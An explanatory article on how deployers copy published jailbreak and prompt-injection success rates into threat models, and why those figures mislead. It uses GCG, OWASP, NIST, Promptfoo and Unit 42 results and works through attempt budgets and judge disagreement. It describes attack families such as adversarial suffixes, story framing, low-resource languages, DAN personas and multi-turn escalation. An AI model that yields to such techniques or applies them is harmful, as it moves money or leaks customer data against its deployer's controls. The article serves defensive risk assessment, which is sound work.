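# How deployers turn published attack results into threat models, and how those models go out of date

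## What attack success rates and threat models are

Developers train language models to refuse requests for certain material, and businesses that build on those models often add their own filters. Researchers publish methods for getting past these safeguards and usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of tested harmful requests on which a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counted the attack as a success. Businesses draw on this research when they write a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, why, with what access and effort, and which defences address each attack. An ASR comes from one experiment on particular models at a particular date, so it can mislead a company that copies it into the threat model for a live product without including those details.

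### What a deployer controls

A deployer is an organisation that puts a language model into a product or service, usually without having trained it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the definitions of the EU's AI Act, uses the word more narrowly, for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. A company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name is a provider, and one that integrates a model into such a system is a downstream provider. A shop that builds a chatbot on a rented model may well be a provider under the Act, but it still faces the deployer's security problem because it has to defend a model it did not make.

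Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop rents the model through an API, which lets its software send text to the model and receive replies. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and chooses the guardrails, the filters or classifiers that block harmful inputs or outputs. It decides which tools the model may call and whether to cap the refund tool at €50. It also sets rate limits on how many messages a customer can send in an hour.

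The shop has no control over how the developer trained the model. It can sometimes fine-tune the model on its own data, but this may accidentally weaken the safeguards. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which even mostly harmless training data weakened a model's refusals.

The shop also doesn't decide when a model is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days on its *Model deprecations* page, and gave 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 30 September to 30 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "gpt-5.6" routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, so a deployer that uses the short name gets whichever model OpenAI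 has assigned to it.

Deployers occasionally lose access to a model without notice. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for every customer. Willison (2026), a software developer who was polling the model once a minute, lost access less than five hours after the directive arrived. The error message told customers to use Opus 4.8. Until Fable 5 came back, any deployer that followed that advice was running a model that its threat model may not have covered.

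### The parts of a threat model

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a proposal for automating part of threat modeling, defines a threat model as a list of the threats to a given application and the measures against them. To draw up the list, a team needs a description of the system and profiles of its likely attackers. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends first identifying what is worth protecting.

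For the shop, these are the money the refund tool can move, the customers' addresses and order histories, and the customers' trust in what the assistant tells them about returns. The next part is the system as it really runs, especially the places where outside text gets in. It gets in through the chat window and through the order records the assistant reads, which include text written by other people, such as a gift message, a delivery note, or a product description from a third-party seller. Microsoft advises teams to treat every such boundary as high-risk by default.

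The most likely attacker is a customer who wants a refund the shop does not owe. This person has an account, access to the chat window and perhaps a few free hours. A fraudster trying to get someone else's address is less common but does more damage. A prankster who wants an embarrassing screenshot is probably common but does little damage.

The best defences still work after an attacker has fooled the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), suggests that deployers design systems as if a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, and a model able to take undesirable actions may take them. At the shop, the order tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the refund tool checks eligibility against the shop's database, and an employee approves anything above €50. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* likewise calls for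 confirmation before high-risk actions. The last part is response, which relies on logs that show what the model read before it acted and a switch that turns the refund tool off.

One entry in this threat model might describe a logged-in customer who, with only chat access and a few dozen tries, talks the assistant into refunding an order that does not qualify. The loss is at most €50 per order, and the defences are the eligibility check, the cap and the rate limit. The final field is for evidence of how likely the attack is to work, and deployers tend to put a published ASR there.

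### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Prompt injection is text that makes a model in an application act against the application developer's instructions, and it often appears in material the model reads for a user. People often confuse the two terms, as Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", has complained. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application, which works only if the application combines a trusted prompt with untrusted text (reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

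NIST's categories are slightly different. It classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's own user. It separately lists indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in a document or web page that the model will later read. The user is then often the victim. Direct and indirect injection both exploit the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, with no reliable marker to distinguish them.

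For the shop's assistant, prompt injection matters more than jailbreaking. A successful jailbreak might put dangerous instructions or abuse on a page with the shop's logo. That would embarrass the shop, but the attacker gains little, since people can strip the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and use that instead. A successful injection can move money or reveal a stranger's address. For a general-purpose chatbot with no tools and no private data, jailbreaking would probably matter more.

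### What attackers can reach, and what they try

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they require. The most demanding need the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, which show how changing each part of the input would change the output. Other attacks need only scores, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some APIs return along with the text. The rest need only queries, in which the attacker sends text and reads the model's reply.

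The shop's customers can only query the model through the shop's interface, behind its system prompt and rate limits. These restrictions offer less protection if the model's weights are public, because anyone can download a copy and practise attacks on it. Attacks also often transfer, meaning that a text found by attacking one model works on another, so NIST counts openly available models as a practical route to attacking closed ones.

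Four families of attack recur in the literature.

- **Suffix attacks** append a machine-optimised and usually unreadable string to a request. The original method needs weights. Yi and colleagues also describe a version that relies on random search and needs only scores.
- **Rewriting by an attacker model** sets one language model to rephrase a request until a judge model reports that the target has complied. It needs queries and no human effort, but it may need many queries, so rate limits and account bans raise its cost.
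- **Hand-written framing** places the request inside a role or a story, or moves it into a form that safety training covered thinly, such as a less common language. It needs only queries and some ingenuity, and other people can copy a version that works.
- **Multi-turn conversations** open with harmless messages and approach the forbidden request by degrees. NIST's example, an attack known as Crescendo, began as a manual technique, and researchers later automated it. A filter that inspects one message at a time may find nothing to block.

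A customer seeking an undeserved refund will most likely try framing or patient conversation, but the best-known attack success rate in the field comes from a suffix attack.

### The 2023 attack known as GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in which a program with access to a model's weights searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A model that begins this way tends to carry on. Earlier automated searches had mostly failed against safety-trained models, but GCG found strings that worked across many different requests, hence "universal" in the title.

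The researchers first attacked models whose weights they had. A suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, succeeded on 98% of 100 requests not used in the search. The equivalent figure for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's small open model, was 84%.

Then they turned to closed models, which they could only query. They optimised two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on the Vicuna models plus two from another open family, Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests for each. They joined the three to make a fourth, then tested all four on 388 requests.

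| Model | Request alone | Best of the three short suffixes | At least one of the four works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the right-hand column, the attacker gets up to four tries per request. For Google's PaLM 2, the researchers also drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied.

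The same four strings were about forty times as successful on GPT-3.5 as on Claude 2. One reason Zou and colleagues offer is that Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers, so an attack developed on Vicuna was more likely to work on GPT-3.5. That explanation has little to do with the general strength of either model's safeguards. They also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had lowered its figures. When the strings failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the readable part, and nearly all of the failures became successes.

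Even the paper's headline figure for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varies by section. The introduction gives "up to 84%", a summary of results gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the detailed results give the 86.6% and 46.9% above. The Llama 2 result is also 84%, so a later document that attributes "84%" to GCG could refer to an attack with full access to a small open model or an attack by query on a large closed one.

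Anthropic retired the Claude Instant 1 models in November 2024 and Claude 2 in July 2025. Requests to them now fail, so deployers cannot repeat the tests in those two rows of the table through Anthropic's API.

### Why the percentage ends up in the risk register

A risk register is a table where a company lists what could go wrong, commonly with a likelihood and an impact for each item. The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The shop can estimate impact fairly easily, but likelihood is hard to estimate because a new assistant has no history of attacks. A published ASR looks like the missing number because it is already a percentage, comes with a citation, and is free to obtain.

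An ASR is at best the probability that an attack works if somebody attempts it with the access, number of tries and target that the researchers chose. It is not the probability that harm occurs. Suppose, with invented traffic figures, that the assistant holds 20,000 conversations a day and that one in a thousand includes an attempt at an undeserved refund, which makes 20 attempts a day. If the shop uses GPT-4's 46.9%, it expects about nine successes a day and, with a €50 cap, a daily loss of up to €470. If it uses Claude 2's 2.1%, it expects a success every two or three days and an average loss of about €21 a day.

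Neither estimate is very reliable. GCG was tested on requests for things like threats, misinformation and help with cybercrime, not on requests for money from a shop. The attempts are also not independent, since a customer who finds wording that works will use it again and may post it online. The €50 limit is more reliable because the shop's own software enforces it.

Microsoft objects to multiplying severity by likelihood. In a system with enough users, something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day, and people may dismiss a severe harm because its tiny likelihood gives it a low score. Microsoft would instead set priorities by impact and use likelihood to choose the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. Under that approach, the leak of a customer's address stays near the top of the shop's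 list whichever row of the GCG table someone has copied into the register.

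## How a research number reaches a deployer's documents

The person who fills in the evidence field of a threat model may never open the attack paper. They may find the attack in a vulnerability catalogue, a list of leading risks, a government taxonomy or a security vendor's test report. They can also rely on the research unknowingly, by using a filter's default settings. Somebody has condensed the research in each of these, and the details needed to interpret an attack success rate are easily lost: the model snapshot (the fixed, dated version the researchers attacked), their access to it, the attempt budget (how many tries they allowed per request), how they judged success, and the date.

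There is a little evidence about where practitioners learn of attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who work in security or machine learning how they keep up with threats. Seven said they actively do. X and LinkedIn were the most popular sources, a few people mentioned blogs or threat bulletins, and one named the proceedings of a research conference. The sample is tiny, the researchers recruited part of it through posters at a 2023 conference, and they did not ask about success rates. The academic half of the study covers 15 students who tried two hacking exercises, not people who publish attacks. Still, if these professionals are at all typical, many deployers first learn of an attack from social media.

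Some of the detail in a result is lost before it leaves academia. In *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) write that recent attacks exceed 90% success even on models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-R1. They cite four papers for this claim but give no attempt budget or judge for any of them. Anyone who copies "90%" from that sentence has merged four experiments into one number. On the next page, the researchers correctly criticise the field for reporting success in incompatible measures.

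### Promptfoo's entry for GCG

Promptfoo makes software for testing language-model applications and runs a public catalogue of attacks taken from research papers. Its entry for GCG, a suffix attack published in 2023, is titled *Universal Adversarial LLM Jailbreak*. The table compares the GCG paper with the entry as it stood on 1 December 2026.

| Detail | Zou and colleagues (July 2023) | Promptfoo (December 2026) |
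|---|---|---|
| Models | Specific versions, such as Vicuna-7B and Claude 2 | Mostly product or family names under "Affected Systems", including ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and LLaMA-2-Chat; specific versions in a separate field |
| Result on closed models | From 2.1% (Claude 2) to 86.6% (GPT-3.5) with four strings | "Significantly higher" on GPT-based models, with no figure |
| Access | Weights of open models to make the strings, queries to use them on closed models | Black-box |
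| Attempt budget | Up to four strings per request on closed models, and eight replies to each prompt for PaLM 2 | Not given |
| Judge | Success if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the request, which may take human judgement to decide | Not given |
| Reproduction | The researchers' own results | Paper-reported, with no documented reproduction |

The entry omits the success rate, the one thing a deployer wants for the likelihood column. It lists only the affected systems, with "ChatGPT" and "Claude" side by side even though their results were very different. The names probably come from the paper's abstract, which mentions the same products and also gives no rates. For a deployer who still needs a number, the easiest one to find is the "up to 84%" in the paper's introduction.

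The format of the entry may be part of the problem. Like a record of an ordinary software flaw, it has an identifier, a list of affected systems and a list of mitigations. That format works well for ordinary software because a given version either has the flaw or doesn't, and an administrator can check which version the server runs. A jailbreak works some of the time, on some requests, after some number of tries. Listing a system as "affected" leaves out those details, and a product name alone doesn't give the administrator a version to check.

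Product names also go out of date at different speeds. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024. Anthropic has retired both Claude models in the GCG table, but a company that uses a Claude model today will still find Claude on the affected list. Anyone who downloaded the Llama-2-Chat weights in 2023 can still run the exact model that the researchers attacked, so the old result still applies to a deployer that hosts it. A careful reader can sort this out from the separate field where Promptfoo lists 15 models that the paper evaluated, but a hurried reader will probably stop at "Affected Systems".

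The black-box label fits someone who pastes an existing string into a chat window, but not someone who makes a new one. For the shop, these are two different attackers. The first is a customer who copies a string that has been public since 2023, which the model's developer has had more than three years to train against. The second has the technical skill to make a new string, and probably wouldn't do that work for a €50 refund.

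Promptfoo's *Adversarial Suffix Jailbreak*, the entry for a suffix attack called GASP, has the same access label. The GASP paper's title describes the method as black-box generation, whereas GCG needs gradients, so the shared label hides a difference in the access each attack requires. The GASP entry is more specific about affected models, listing versions such as LLaMA-3.1-8B-instruct, but the list opens with all language models "susceptible to prompt injection attacks", which rules out very little. Like the other entry, it gives no success rate, attempt budget or judge. This suggests that the gaps come from the template, though two entries are a small sample of the catalogue.

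Promptfoo's GCG entry leaves the severity unrated, links to the paper and warns that nobody has independently verified the finding. The same warning appears on the GASP entry, so it reflects how the catalogue works and says little about GCG. Other researchers have rerun GCG many times since 2023, so a deployer would be wrong to doubt the attack because the entry lists "no documented reproduction". The better reason for doubt is that the closed models in the original test are old.

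### Risk lists and government taxonomies

Deployers often organise a threat model around a list of leading risks. The best-known list comes from OWASP, a non-profit that has long published such lists for web security. Its 2025 top ten for language-model applications begins with *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. OWASP released that edition on 18 November 2024 and its successor on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

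One of the entry's nine example scenarios is an adversarial suffix, in which an attacker appends a seemingly meaningless string to a prompt and gets past the safety measures. The scenario has no citation. The GCG paper appears further down, in a list of 14 reference links that give titles and sometimes a publisher, but no dates or model names. OWASP does not say which links support which scenarios. One paper is listed twice, and two links concern ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI had shut down in April 2024, seven months before the list came out. The email-assistant scenario is easier to trace because OWASP gives the public identifier of a real software flaw, CVE-2024-5184.

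OWASP also moves the GCG result under the heading of prompt injection. It treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, whereas Willison separates the two, and the harms it lists for prompt injection include unauthorised access to the functions an application can call. If the shop adds OWASP's heading to its risk register and enters GCG's percentage beside it, the register will pair a figure for harmful text with a risk about refunds and customer records.

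Most of OWASP's advice is little affected by old references. Several of its seven recommended measures, such as giving the application the least privilege it needs and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, would still be sound whatever the attack success rate. Filtering is more likely to become outdated, because a filter has to recognise attacks, and attackers may no longer use the ones it was designed to catch.

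Government taxonomies have much fuller references. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published in March 2025, has a numbered bibliography that lets a reader date nearly every claim. In the part on mitigations, NIST states that current models "remain highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection, citing a paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion on simple adaptive attacks, first posted in April 2024, and the UK AI Safety Institute's May 2024 evaluation update. For a similar statement a few pages earlier, NIST also cites an August 2023 study by Shen and colleagues of jailbreak prompts found in the wild.

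| Document | Attack evidence it cites | Age at publication | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, November 2024 | GCG, July 2023 | 16 months | 41 months |
| NIST, March 2025 | Shen and colleagues, August 2023 | 19 months | 40 months |
| NIST, March 2025 | Andriushchenko and colleagues, April 2024 | 11 months | 32 months |
| NIST, March 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | 10 months | 31 months |

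Ten months is quick for a government document, and the delay is the ordinary one between drafting and publication. Many of the web pages in the bibliography were accessed in August 2024, seven months before the document was published. But neither of NIST's statements names a model, so the models that "current" seems to cover change as the document ages. The UK institute's tests could not have covered any model released after May 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched that June and which NIST lists in its bibliography.

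When NIST does copy a number, it leaves out the names of the models. It reports that a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts "across certain model and dataset pairs", and that attacks can reveal information such as email addresses at rates above 8% "for certain models". The shop has a system prompt and holds email addresses, so both figures look relevant, but it can't tell whether either applies without going back to the sources to see which models were tested.

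NIST warns that evaluations measure a model's vulnerabilities at a particular moment, and that the assessment may change when new attacks appear or the model improves. It also says that results from different papers routinely can't be compared, and it deliberately doesn't address how organisations should make decisions based on the evidence. A deployer can therefore use the taxonomy as NIST intended, to name and sort attacks, but NIST chose not to provide likelihoods.

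In the cases above, two widely used documents cited attack evidence that was between 10 and 19 months old on the day they came out, and neither stated beside the claim which models the evidence was about. A few documents can't show how old the attack evidence in practitioner documents usually is. That would take an audit that sampled many catalogues, risk lists and company registers and dated the experiment behind each claim.

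### A vendor that ran its own tests

Security vendors sometimes collect new evidence. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 consumer products through their web interfaces, using each product's default model. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports the results, which were current as of 10 November 2024. The team tried eight strategies, six that use a single message and two that build up over several turns, for each of eight goals, such as obtaining malware or the product's system prompt. It wrote five prompts for each strategy, sent each prompt five times, and judged the replies by hand. It made 3,400 attempts per goal and 27,200 in all.

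The report therefore includes four of the five details that tend to get lost: access, attempt budget, judge and date. It omits the fifth, the target, because Unit 42 anonymised the products to avoid creating false impressions about particular providers. It doesn't name the underlying models either, so a deployer can read what happened to "App14" in November 2024 but can't tell whether App14 ran on the model the deployer rents.

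The report is most useful on the attacks that had stopped working. "Do anything now" (DAN), a family of prompts that ask a model to adopt an unrestricted persona, succeeded in only 7.5% to 9.2% of attempts, depending on the goal. NIST's taxonomy, published four months later, gives DAN as an example of role-play attacks with no indication of how well it still worked. Unit 42 thinks developers had trained their models against DAN. That is plausible, but the team did not test older versions of the same products, so it can't tell whether the cause was better training, new filters or a change of model. Newer framings did far better. Storytelling, which hides the request inside a narrative, worked in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts.

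Even a percentage taken directly from the original report can mislead. One of Unit 42's main findings is that multi-turn strategies are generally more effective than single-message ones at getting harmful content, with average success rates of 54.6% and 28.3% for malware. But the single-message average includes strategies that almost never produce malware, while the multi-turn average covers two strategies the team picked because they seemed the most effective. Unit 42 acknowledges this bias. Storytelling, a single-message strategy, reached 73.9% on malware, higher than either multi-turn strategy. Real attackers can choose the method that works, so a deployer who copied 28.3% as "the single-message rate" would understate the success rate of the best single-message attack by more than half.

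Averaging over products causes a similar problem, because the average may not match the rate for any single product. One old attack tries to make a model leak its training data by having it repeat a token many times. Unit 42 gives its success rate as 2.4%, which is about ten successes in 425 attempts. Only one of the seventeen products leaked in these tests, so those successes must all have come from its 25 attempts, a rate of about 40%.

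Palo Alto Networks sells products that address the problems its researchers describe, and the report promotes them, which is a reason to look for independent results as well. But unlike Promptfoo's entry, the report describes its method in enough detail for a sceptical reader to check the arithmetic. It also advises deployers to switch on the strongest filter settings available, though how much this helps depends largely on what the filters were trained to catch.

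### Test sets and filter defaults

A deployer can rely on old attack results without reading about any attack. The maker of a guardrail can collect known attack prompts and ordinary prompts, find a setting that separates them, and ship it as the default, as NVIDIA did with the perplexity thresholds in its guardrail software. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high and ordinary prose scores low. A deployer that keeps the default is relying on the maker's experiment, but its configuration doesn't record the attacks, models or year used to choose the number.

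Public collections of attack prompts also carry old evidence into filters and test suites. Hong and colleagues found that most existing resources over-represent early single-message attacks in the style of DAN, and that public collections rarely record the knowledge or resources an attacker needed. Their own collection has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources, and it labels whether each prompt is a jailbreak, where it came from and what tactic it uses. It doesn't label the knowledge or resources needed either, although they propose separate machine-readable profiles that would state query limits, budget and access. If the shop tests its assistant on a collection full of DAN prompts, it will probably get a reassuring score, because DAN was already failing more than nine times in ten in November 2024.

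A document can list a defence and the attack that defeats it without linking the two. In its list of mitigations, NIST cites early work suggesting that perplexity can help detect anomalous input, including a source from 2023. Four pages earlier, in its list of attacks, it cites a 2024 method for producing attacks with low perplexity. A team that goes straight to the mitigations to choose a filter will miss the newer paper.

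### Why attacks are better documented than defences

All these routes start from published research, and researchers publish more about attacks than companies do about how they stop them. In the position paper *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (May 2026) classified the works cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 in security venues and close to even in AI venues.

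The overall imbalance between attack and defence papers is modest and depends heavily on which reviews were counted. One review of a single class of attack cited about 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Reviews organised around a defensive method, including one on jailbreak guardrails, cited more defence papers than attack papers.

Zhang's argument about standards of proof is more persuasive than the count. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system less useful. An attack result is therefore a claim that something happened at least once. A catalogue entry headed "Affected Systems" makes it read more like a claim about every case, which is closer to what a defence paper has to support.

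The other half of the explanation is commercial. Zhang argues that companies have strong reasons to protect their models but little reason to describe the protections in public, so the literature may contain few defences even where companies use them. The direct evidence is thin, and comes mainly from one review whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model extraction, the theft of a model by querying it. Model extraction is quite different from jailbreaking, and Zhang accepts that the remark doesn't prove such defences are absent. Companies also publish some of their defensive work. Still, the GCG researchers' unconfirmed suspicion about Claude's content filter is a small example of Zhang's point.

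The shop is in a similar position with its own supplier. It can look up dozens of attacks on the kind of model it rents, each with a linked paper, but may find very little about the filters the supplier currently runs. A register built from public sources will therefore tend to overstate how often known attacks succeed against a well-defended product. It can also understate the risk, because attackers who find a working method don't have to publish it, and NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, more resources or better luck can achieve.

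## How to read a published success rate

A deployer that goes back to the original paper and copies the figure correctly still has to work out what the percentage counts. Usually it counts requests, and one accepted reply is enough for a request to count as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of the attack success rate as:

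ASR(J, K) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K]

The list has n requests, and yᵢₜ is the model's reply to request qᵢ on try t. J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and K is the attempt budget. The term 1[…] equals 1 if any of the replies passed and 0 if none did. An ASR of 80% on 50 requests therefore means that 40 requests produced at least one reply the judge accepted. That is 40 accepted replies out of 50 if K is 1, but it could be 40 out of 5,000 if K is 100.

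Researchers can thus raise an ASR without improving the attack, by allowing more tries or using a more lenient judge.

### More tries, higher rates

If every try has the same probability p of success and no try affects another, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For an attack that works 1% of the time, this gives about 5% after 5 tries, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400.

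If the shop's rate limit stops a customer after five tries in an hour, that customer has about a 5% chance of success. A paper that allowed 90 tries would report about 60% for the same attack on the same assistant. But the limit resets every hour, so a customer who comes back for 18 hours also gets 90 tries. The right K for the shop is the number of tries someone gets before the shop notices and blocks the account, which may be much higher than the hourly limit.

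One attack can outscore another because it got more tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a paper in which an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% on Llama 2 13B, while GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It got 392 replies to each request, while GCG got one. An attack that works on 1% of tries would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better method.

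The same researchers then measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very random setting, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may not reflect a real difference. An attack paper with a large budget should at least show that its method beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

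Researchers also choose an attack's settings, and the headline ASR often comes from the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine settings of PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request to another, on 100 requests to the small open model Mistral-7B. The best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average setting on 40%, but 88% of requests succeeded under at least one setting. A headline of 69% would overstate what an attacker gets from a typical setting and understate what a patient attacker gets by trying all nine. Some of the increase from 69% to 88% may come from the extra tries, because Maple and colleagues did not give the best setting as many tries as all nine had together.

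### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Attackers usually learn from failure, which breaks the assumption that tries are independent. A customer whose first story fails can use the assistant's explanation to revise it, so the fifth try may be far more likely to work than the first. But if the model consistently refuses a message, sending the same message a fiftieth time adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

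The formula also overstates the result whenever it uses an average success rate for requests that differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on half the requests and never works on the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 90 tries at each request the attack has succeeded on about 42% of them instead of the 60% the formula gives, and it can never get past 50%.

Real requests differ greatly in how often they succeed. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some succeeded on nearly every try, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues tried to account for this variation by fitting a curve (a Beta distribution) to the success probabilities across requests. They used 100 tries per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 tries,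 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate directly, gave an estimate that was 12 points too low because it treated requests that had failed 100 times as impossible, and some of those later succeeded. The curve may not suit every attack, since a single Beta distribution could not fit the results in *Depth, Not Breadth*, where most requests were either very easy or very hard.

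Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a request's spelling and capitalisation did worse on the first try than a model trained to write suffixes, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A deployer that strictly limits tries could reasonably worry about different attacks than one that sets no limit.

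### What the judge counts

An October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much a success rate depends on the judge. The researchers ran eight attacks on three open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests, and applied three judging procedures. The first, keyword matching, counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second uses a classifier that other researchers had trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies. In the third, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark and scores whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

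The table gives the rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

The low-resource-language attack translates the request into a language with little training text, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back. It ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 only translated the request into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

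The model judge counted more than a third of DeepInception's replies as successes, while the classifier counted none, so the judge is not simply the stricter of the two. Without human labels for each reply, nobody can tell how much of this disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from different definitions of success.

GCG's success rates on Llama 2 alone were 34%, 4% and 18%, compared with 84% in the original 2023 paper. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attacks to their own computing resources and did not try to reproduce the published scores, so their lower scores do not refute the earlier result. But a deployer who looks up GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B could now find any of these four numbers.

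A follow-up on Vicuna changed how many replies each attack could use per request. An attack that rewrites the request had scored 64% with up to 25 replies, while DeepInception had scored 32% with one. When each attack could use at most five replies, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may explain only part of the reversal.

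The last experiment used no attack. The researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one try per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three scoring procedures. With 100 tries, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. Repetition probably got harmful answers to many of the requests, but roughly half of the successes under keyword matching seem to be incoherent or useless text.

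A deployer can learn little from these rates about a current hosted model. All three targets are small, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023. The researchers ran the full experiment once and had not validated the Qwen3 judge, which also helped construct two of the attacks. The evidence about judging is stronger, because a gap of 93 points on 150 cases is too large to be due to chance.

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between commercial models. Chouldechova and colleagues point to results from the paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that NIST cites as evidence that current models are vulnerable. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. A deployer choosing the model with the lower rate would have picked Haiku using the first judge and Sonnet using the second.

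Newer judges have not removed the problem. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two recently released judge models gave rates about 30% apart for the same target. A model judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that ASRs fell by 12 to 24 points when a judge had to return ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop vanished when they turned off the randomness in the judge's output. They used only ten prompts, so the sizes are rough, but researchers can avoid this noise simply by using the same setting.

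### How often judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies, one of 400 and one of 330. The best was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT's scoring instructions came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement.

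Overall agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, gives one overall verdict per reply and agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set. But only 73 of those 330 replies were successes, so a judge that rejected every reply would have agreed with people on 78%. Of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge accepted as successes, people agreed with only 64.7%. The share of failures that a judge wrongly accepts is more useful to a deployer reading an ASR than overall agreement, because each of those mistakes adds a success to the count.

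Both sets are in English, and the replies come from older models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. JADES's team made the first set, which might have helped JADES there, but JADES also won on the second set, which came from a team that had built another of the six judges.

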